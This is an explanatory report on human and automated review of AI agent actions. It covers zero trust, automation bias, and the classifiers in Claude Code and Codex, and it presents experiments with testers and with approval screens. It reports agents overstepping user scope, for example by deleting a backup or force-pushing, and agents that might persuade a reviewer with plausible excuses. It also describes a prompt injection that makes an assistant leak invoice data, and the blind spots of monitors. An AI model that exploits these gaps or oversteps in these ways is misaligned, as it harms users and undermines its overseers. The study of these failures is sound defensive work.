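# Human oversight in automated trust architectures: where review fits, how it is designed, and whether it catches errors

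## Automated trust decisions and the places a person can review them

An automated trust architecture is a system in which software decides whether to trust a request, action, payment or claim, and enforces the decision. Examples include the filter that freezes a suspicious card payment and the software that decides whether an employee may open a file. A more recent case is the AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. Before an agent sends an email or deletes a database, some component has to decide whether to allow it.

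People can take part in such decisions in different ways. A clerk may confirm every payment, or a committee may meet twice a year to revise the rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, centres its definition of human oversight on the "active involvement" of at least one human operator. In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) adds that how well oversight works depends heavily on its design, and that processing with a high risk to people's rights needs more formal and fail-safe procedures than low-risk processing. The practical questions are where a person can usefully step in between request and action, and how often that person notices when the software is wrong.

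### The path of one request

Under the older "perimeter" model in computer security, an organisation checked people and devices at the edge of its network and trusted whatever was inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. John Kindervag, while at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" for a model in which software evaluates each request separately and does not trust it just because it comes from inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the perimeter to an airport checkpoint, where passengers are checked once and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust makes the boarding area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to each resource.

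The checkpoint has two parts. When someone in a human resources department asks to open a personnel record, for example, a policy decision point decides whether to grant the request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection.

The system first gathers evidence. A small program on the employee's laptop forwards the request to the decision point. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists the relevant facts, including the user's identity, role, location and consistency of behaviour, the health of the device, and the sensitivity of the record. Outside feeds may add information about current attacks.

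The decision point then applies a rule, which Rose and colleagues call the trust algorithm. In a criteria-based version, the request must meet every condition on a list. A score-based version adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. A "singular" algorithm evaluates each request on its own, while a "contextual" one also uses the same person's recent activity. If the employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly passes 100, a contextual algorithm can raise an alert, but a singular one may miss the change because each request is permissible on its own.

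The system then decides whether to grant access, deny it, or withdraw access it granted earlier. Some score-based systems can also grant less than the employee wanted, such as permission to read the record but not change it. The decision point sends its instructions to the enforcement point, and the connection opens. It closes when the work is finished or a security alert ends it. Finally, the system logs the decision, and the organisation uses such logs to refine its rules and look for attacks.

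No person acts between the click and the opened record, though administrators wrote the rules beforehand and somebody may read the log later. Rose and colleagues wrote for organisations' own networks and excluded anonymous public services, but the same sequence of evidence, rule, decision, enforcement and record also describes how a benefits agency's software pays or refuses a claim. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), a design proposal from an author at the company Kamiwaza, extends zero trust to AI agents by moving the check again, from each request to each step an agent takes.

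### Where a person can act

A person can enter this path at six places.

- People write the rules before any request arrives. A standing rule (allow, ask or never) settles every later action of its kind, so one human decision may govern thousands of automated ones.
- A reviewer can approve each action. The system stops at an approval gate and cannot proceed until the reviewer says yes.
- A reviewer can receive escalated cases. A rule or a model selects a few cases for human attention and the software settles the rest.
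- An operator can watch the system run and stop it. The action goes ahead unless the operator intervenes.
- An auditor can examine a sample of past decisions. This comes too late for the cases in the sample, though it can correct the rule that produced them.
- An official or tribunal can hear appeals. The person whom the decision affected starts the review, and has to know about the decision in order to do so.

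Engineers usually describe these roles as "in the loop," "on the loop," or "over the loop." A person in the loop must act before the system can continue, which covers the approval gate and any escalated case that waits for an answer. A person on the loop watches a running system and can halt it. Writers use "over the loop" less consistently. Some mean supervision with the power to take over, while others mean setting the terms on which the system runs, which includes writing rules and conducting audits. Appeals don't fit any of these labels well.

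The effect of a review point depends largely on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. An approval gate blocks the action until someone approves it, so an absent or overworked reviewer causes delay. If an operator only monitors the system, the action goes ahead unless they intervene, and the same absence can allow harm. When a system escalates a case to a person, its designer has to choose whether the action waits for a response or proceeds without one.

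Escalation also depends on the software detecting the cases it handles badly. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists as a myth the idea that systems reliably hand control to people in unusual situations. Most systems cannot accurately detect their own limits. A mistake made with high confidence therefore tends to bypass the reviewer, and only an audit or an appeal will find it.

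Rule-writing includes more than the settings of a trust algorithm. It also includes ethical review, in which people outside the development team examine whether an organisation should build or use a system, and policy governance, the process by which people set, change and suspend the rules. Rule-writing itself needs oversight. Rose and colleagues warn that any administrator with access to the decision point's rules could make unapproved changes or disruptive mistakes, and they want every change logged and open to audit. They also suggest running new rules in a "reporting-only" mode at first, in which the system grants most requests and people compare the logs with what the rules would have done. Reviewers can then see errors in the rules before they affect many people.

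An automated reviewer, which is a separate model or classifier, can also replace the person at an approval gate. In AI agents, the gate is part of the "harness", the software around the language model, so a developer can add, move or remove a gate without retraining the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists human oversight and approval gates among six dimensions of harness design.

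### Measuring a reviewer

Prevalence is the share of harmful or wrong cases among those a reviewer sees. If a reviewer sees 10,000 requests and 100 are harmful, prevalence is 1 per cent. If the reviewer stops 80 of those 100, the catch rate is 80 per cent. If the reviewer also stops 495 of the 9,900 harmless requests, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent.

These figures sound respectable, yet the reviewer has stopped 575 requests and was right about 80 of them, roughly one in seven. In general, with prevalence *p*, catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of stops that are justified is

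*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, there are so many harmless requests that false alarms outnumber correct stops even at a low false alarm rate. If a filter clears 9,500 of the harmless requests and sends the reviewer the remaining 500 requests, including all 100 harmful ones, prevalence rises to 20 per cent. With the same catch rate and false alarm rate, the reviewer then stops 80 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, so four in five stops are correct.

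This arithmetic is the main argument for escalation, but it assumes a perfect filter. If the filter had let 30 of the harmful requests through, the reviewer would have seen 70 and stopped 56. The reviewer would still have caught 80 per cent of the harmful requests they saw, but the system as a whole would have caught 56 per cent. A reviewer's catch rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which cases reached the reviewer.

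Agreement between reviewer and software is a poor substitute for these measures. Someone who approved all 10,000 requests without reading them would be correct 99 per cent of the time but catch none of the harmful ones. To estimate a catch rate, an organisation needs an independent way to learn which approved cases were harmful, such as a careful audit of a random sample or a set of test cases with known answers.

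The example also keeps the catch rate constant as prevalence changes, but research on people who supervise machines gives reasons to doubt that it would stay constant.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The concern grew out of work on pilots and plant operators, whose jobs had shifted from controlling equipment to supervising the computers that controlled it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. One of these tasks is to monitor a system that the company installed because it does the job better than they do.

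Bainbridge doubted that people can watch reliably for rare events. She cited vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not check equipment closely after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. On this account, people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

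She also observed that skills fade without use, so an operator who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner when taking over. She noted that operators need time to build context too, and that those at manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. A reviewer who opens a single escalated case has had no such preparation, and the case is probably harder than average because the software has already handled the easy ones.

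*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed. Complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated task, appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the machine failed to flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. Training and instructions do not prevent these errors, so an organisation whose main safeguard is a trained reviewer is still exposed to them.

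An approval gate avoids part of the vigilance problem because it interrupts the reviewer and requires an answer. The half-hour limit applies to watching for rare signals and does not carry over directly to someone who must respond to every case. But frequent interruption leads to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with many routine approval requests. Bainbridge described a similar problem in control rooms, where a proliferation of flashing red lights "will confuse rather than help". Rose and colleagues describe a related problem, "security fatigue", in which so many security policies and challenges confront users that their productivity suffers. This is evidence of lost productivity more than of missed attacks, and in 2020 they knew of no rigorous study of how users behave under a full zero trust system.

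More checking can worsen performance. Bainbridge reports an experiment by Ephrath in which performance fell when operators had a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. She also rejects making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

### Why systems built for full automation resist review

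Adding a reviewer to a finished system is harder than it looks on a diagram, partly because of the system's speed. The core of Tallam's policy engine reaches a decision in a few millionths of a second. Bainbridge had already concluded that when a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. At most, a person can judge whether the results look acceptable. If the organisation bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

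The volume of requests makes this problem worse. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request needs more than 83 hours for the 10,000 in the example above. Zero trust adds to the load because smaller trusted areas mean more checkpoints, and checking each step of an AI agent's work multiplies them again. Grouping requests would save time, but Tallam points out that an agent can do damage through a sequence of steps that are each permissible, such as reading a confidential file and later sending a message outside the company. A reviewer who sees only the message would miss the sequence, as a singular trust algorithm would.

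Many systems also cannot hold a request while a person reviews it. Tallam writes that existing policy engines can return only "allow" or "deny", not "escalate to a human" or "defer". An engineer who wants a person to review a request must therefore either deny it, which halts the work, or allow it and arrange the review afterwards. In the NIST model, the decision point can put a session on hold, but it does so to recheck the user's credentials. Tallam proposes six further responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Tallam has tested the core software but leaves a trial of the full system with working agents as the next step.

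Whether a pause is desirable depends on its consequences. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she saw no role for the operator. She argued that the response must be automatic and reliable, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. An outgoing email can usually wait an hour for a reviewer, but a card payment at a shop till cannot.

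The records of these decisions can also be hard to review. Logs in a zero trust system are used largely to tune rules and detect attacks, often by other software. The reviewer may see a score-based decision as a number above or below a threshold, and the weights behind it may be part of a vendor's proprietary algorithm. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a pace that they can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the steps to find the point of disagreement. Tallam proposes that every decision produce a complete, tamper-evident record designed for auditors, regulators and incident responders. Such a record can establish what the software did and under whose authority, but a caseworker with a few minutes per case also needs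 it in a readable form.

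## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands in the shell, a text interface for operating a computer. Many of these agents run on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges, so a bad command can delete a week's work or leak a password. At first, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both required the developer's approval for nearly every change. During 2026, both companies moved most of those approvals to an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested its reviewer and a large group of people on the same dangerous commands.

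### The first approval gates

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original settings required approval for every file write and shell command. The first default in OpenAI's Codex, called "Suggest", let the agent read any file in the project but required approval for all file changes and for any shell command that did more than read. The developer saw the proposed command and could accept it, refuse it or, in some cases, choose "don't ask again", which made the answer a standing rule.

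Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that developers accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. These rates do not prove that developers were careless, because harmful requests may be rare.

Developers' settings are better evidence that many had stopped reviewing. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counted 5 per cent who allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can write a program that does almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*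 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar Python rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic usage study in which experienced users had moved from approving actions to watching the agent run. They approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual.

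The companies also reduced the number of prompts with a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on which files and networks a command can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code that lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic saw 84 per cent fewer prompts as a result. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, which edits files and runs commands in its working folder automatically but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Anthropic calls this approach containment and has put more engineering effort into it than into supervising individual actions. A sandbox works even when nobody is paying attention, but it does not protect the files inside it.

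### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and together they covered 13 agent products. The reports consisted of 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of a possible attack and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

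User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, possibly because of approval fatigue. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the user had faced a prompt that did not give enough information to judge the action, a problem that fatigue does not explain. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, and even a developer who reads the command carefully cannot tell what it will do.

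Besides failures by people, Zhong and colleagues found failures in the harness in 218 reports and mistakes by the model in 168, again with overlaps. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40 per cent involved permanent loss.

The collection cannot show how often prompts fail, because successful reviews are mostly missing from public reports. A developer who refuses a bad command loses nothing and has little reason to write about it. The categories also involve some judgement, since the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290 and then reviewed its output.

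### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. It puts an automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, at the approval step. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in the project's history), and the agent proposes a command that deletes branches from the shared server. The classifier would review that command before it runs.

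Claude Code first checks the action against standing rules. A built-in allowlist covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and developers can add their own rules. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends the broadest of the developers' rules, including those that allow any shell command or any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a particular test, stay in force.

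Claude Code allows most edits to files inside the project folder without checking them with the classifier. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect and reverse these edits through version control, which records each change to a project. Review of these edits is therefore left until the code is finished.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including the branch deletion. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic ran the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The fast stage flagged 8.5 per cent of them, and the second stage cleared most of those, so the full system blocked 0.4 per cent, or about 40 actions. The second stage also cleared some actions that the first had been right to flag. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped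 its instructions, the miss rate was 6.6 per cent for the fast stage alone and 17 per cent for the two together.

In the original design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed and earlier actions. Claude Code removed the agent's explanations because the agent might use them to persuade the classifier with a plausible excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removed tool output, which can contain text from web pages or files that an attacker wrote. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious instructions.

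Without this material, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked up that job ID or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's explanations and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching overstepping. Also withholding the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier now also receives the project's written instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the result of a check for such work.

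If the classifier blocks the branch deletion, Claude Code returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer route and not try to get around the block. The agent might list the branches and ask which ones to delete. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry and does not end the session. After 3 consecutive blocks, or 20 in the session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

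Unattended runs have no user to ask. In the March design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent continues with its other work.

Neither limit counts harmful actions that the classifier wrongly allows, so returning decisions to a person protects only against an agent that keeps trying to do something the classifier has recognised as dangerous.

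### How Codex Auto-review decides

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. In Codex, most actions run inside the sandbox, and the automated reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to 3, a factor of 240, although the proportions vary with the work and the settings.

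The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower task. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the exact request and a short record of the session, including the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant actions and tool output. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks to fill gaps, though it rarely does. OpenAI gives its reviewer the agent's account of its work and the results of its commands, both of which Anthropic withholds from its reviewer. This helps OpenAI's reviewer trace the source of a file name or job number, but it also exposes the reviewer to misleading text.

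A denial goes back to the main agent with a reason, and the agent must then find a materially safer method or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 consecutive denials, or after 10 denials among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

OpenAI tested the reviewer on past requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1 per cent of them. This measures how often it agreed with users, who may have approved requests without reading them, not how often it caught bad requests. On artificial cases of overstepping, it stopped 90.3 per cent. That figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate, because Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions.

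People also review records after the fact. OpenAI (2026) says it logs users' requests, approval decisions and results. When security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI system examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether something went wrong.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human review. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

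The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

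Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is 6 more (0.6 percentage points) than the classifier alone and 800 more (76 points) than the person alone.

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed (about 5 per cent), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (14.6 per cent). If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The number is small, but it suggests that commands that looked harmless to the classifier tended to look harmless to people too.

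The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If testers who approve quickly also tend to reach more prompts, that difference accounts for part of the fall. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

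### Limits of the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database, and they knew less about what a normal command would look like in those projects. A developer working on a company's live service has more reason to read the prompt and is better placed to understand it. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The 13.6 per cent catch rate therefore applies to this setting and should not be taken as the rate for developers in general.

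The experiment also tested each person on only one clearly dangerous command. This is reasonably close to real work, where harmful commands are rare, but it leaves out actions whose danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for either side of the experiment. A reviewer who refused every command would have caught all 1,053, so the catch rates don't show whether the classifier lets ordinary work through. A separate check on this is that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of employees' actions in March.

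The 52 real cases are a harder test of the classifier. It missed about nine of them, or 17 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since testing this version in March. Anthropic took some of the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so real developers evidently catch some oversteps in their own work, though the set cannot show what share.

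Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, developers chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. If the safety system flagged more auto mode sessions for minor reasons, that would also lower the auto mode rate without the mode being any safer.

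Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. In March it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured what people do during a long run of mostly routine prompts, not what an engineer does when examining one planned change to a live database. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, showed that both companies' reviewers could still approve harmful actions, and both have worked to fix the problems found.

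The kind of decision also seems to matter. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts editing, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of prompts for individual actions. A plan appears once per task and describes the agent's intended work in terms the developer can compare with the original request, whereas a prompt shows one command out of dozens. The gap suggests that people engage more with plans, but the 39 per cent figure does not measure how often they catch errors, since many rejections probably mean that the developer wanted a different approach. A sound plan can also still lead to a harmful command later.

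### How far a user's consent reaches

In most of the misses Anthropic examined from the 52 cases, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said covered the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes awaiting review). The agent then tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history and can destroy other people's changes. The user asked for a clean-up but never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's one earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

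The classifier now follows more detailed rules on consent, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. A general request such as "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Naming only the type of action, as in "you can force-push", does not lift the block, because the message does not say which branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says that it also applies to later ones. Some prohibitions, including the one against sending private data outside the organisation, apply whatever the user says in the conversation.

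Overrides are even narrower in Codex. Unlike "don't ask again", a user's approval after a denial covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Limits on consent can also get lost. If a developer tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the developer lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, which can remove the message. Zhong and colleagues counted 28 reports of agents losing an instruction from their working memory. Anthropic advises developers who need a guarantee to write a standing rule.

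The agent has to judge the scope of a request before any reviewer does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceeded the scope of harmless tasks with the permission gate switched off. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only backup of a set of live passwords. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the backup.

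Researchers ran otherwise identical scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 per cent of the paired scenarios without the paragraph and in none with it. People rarely write such a paragraph, so tests that include one make agents look safer than they are in practice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) also found that agents across several products and models acted on the wrong target or beyond the intended scope when instructions left those details out.

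The harness made a large difference to how often agents overstepped. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model it used. The range for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI was 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Qu and colleagues did not measure how well people answered the agents' questions, but an agent that asks "Should I delete this backup too?" gives the user a clearer decision than a prompt showing a deletion command.

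Unclear consent also makes the automated reviewer less reliable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left the scope or risk unstated, and it missed a much larger share of unsafe actions than in Anthropic's own cases. They attribute the gap to a different kind of workload and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's figure.

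### Judging a command by its effects

An automated reviewer can understand what the user wants and still not know what a command will do. The same cleanup command may delete only temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, because each project defines the command in a separate file. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 tasks in which an ordinary request ran a tool containing hidden harmful code. Each task was paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two versions apart.

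Extra caution did not help much when the reviewer lacked information about a command's effects. A model given the full conversation but no such information still allowed harm in 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked the command in 61.8 per cent of the matching safe tasks. The researchers then built Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses the command, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm fell to 7.8 per cent and mistaken blocks to 1 per cent.

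Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program, where harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks. Replacing auto mode with Caper reduced this to 6.9 per cent. They used another company's model as the classifier, so the first figure does not measure Anthropic's shipped product. Both runs used the same reviewing model, however, so the comparison still shows something about the value of seeing effects. Caper is limited because it cannot undo effects that leave the isolated copy, and because a tool may behave differently the next time it runs.

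People at a permission prompt lack the same information, as the 31 uninformative approvals show. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, shows the agent what each command did, and lets the user accept or discard everything at the end. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 stayed in the temporary area, where the user could reject them. The user makes one decision about the results instead of many about individual commands, but discarding the changes cannot undo the leak of a password already sent from the machine. Researchers have separately tested what an approval screen should show people, using consumer assistants.

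### Auto mode as the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow on those plans a week later. According to Anthropic's current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations with settings for US health-privacy law, as do unattended runs, in which Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. At OpenAI, Auto-review already accounted for most internal use of the Codex desktop app by the end of April.

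Developers who want a person to approve a particular kind of action now have to configure that requirement explicitly. An "ask" rule in Claude Code forces a prompt even in auto mode, for example before the agent sends changes to a shared repository. A "deny" rule blocks the action before it reaches the classifier. Anthropic warns that its example "ask" rules match only the beginning of a command, so the same action written differently can run without a prompt. For a more reliable check, the developer has to add a script that inspects the whole command.

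## Approving an AI assistant's messages, file transfers and purchases

A consumer assistant is an AI agent that handles everyday tasks such as answering email, sharing documents and booking travel. Most of its users are not programmers and cannot judge an action by reading a command. They also have fewer ways to repair a mistake, since a message that a stranger has read cannot be taken back, whereas version control can restore a deleted line of code.

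Users can control what an assistant does in three main ways. They can have it ask before each action, or they can set standing rules. For purchases, they can also sign a digital authorisation that states what the assistant may buy, and the shop and the payment companies check it. Researchers tested the first two methods on volunteers in 2026. Signed authorisations are newer, and most of what we know about them comes from technical specifications.

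### A harmless-looking request

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, illustrate a weakness of approval prompts with an example about invoices. A user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note, a technique known as prompt injection. The assistant follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

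This request looks fine because the assistant is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Sending it breaks the user's instruction only because of what the assistant put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as distinct from a local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, which is visible in the request itself.

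### The approval-screen experiment

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens:

- The conventional screen gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed screen showed the exact details of the action.
- The log screen added the user's original instructions and a list, in time order, of what the assistant had done.
- The organised screen gave the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's instruction, showed the exact action and stated the combined effect just above the decision buttons.

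In the invoice example, the organised screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the assistant would send it to the auditor. It highlights the two log entries that support this. It does not label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the instruction to send only totals.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

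| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Organised | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Volunteers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the conventional screen and 39 with the log. A screen that organised the same facts better reduced the number to 29, but this further drop could be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, the organised screen had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

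With its extra information, the organised screen took about twice as long to use as the conventional one, and volunteers found it considerably more demanding. They also refused 17 of 120 harmless requests, compared with 10 on the conventional screen. A general reluctance to approve anything could therefore explain part of the fall in unsafe approvals, but probably not most of it, because refusals rose by about 31 percentage points for unsafe requests and only 6 for harmless ones.

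Those extra refusals matter more when harmful requests are rare. If 1 per cent of requests were harmful, only about one refusal in twenty would be justified at the rates measured for the organised screen. The catch rate might also be lower than in this study, where half of the requests were harmful. The 1,053 testers in the coding experiment each saw only one dangerous command, and their catch rate was much lower.

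The organised screen also did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. The samples are small, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain through several files. They propose showing a diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

### Software that traces the effects

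The volunteers saw accurate statements of each action's effects. A working assistant would need software to produce these statements, so Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the assistant does and ignores the assistant's own account of it. Whenever the assistant creates a file, the monitor links it to every source the assistant used. This can overstate what the file contains, but it prevents the monitor from losing track of sensitive material. Before an important action, the monitor compares the expected effect with the user's instruction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

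In a test on 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless cases and returned "unknown" for 2. Without the record of where files came from, the monitor flagged only 60.0 per cent of cumulative violations, down from 86.2 per cent.

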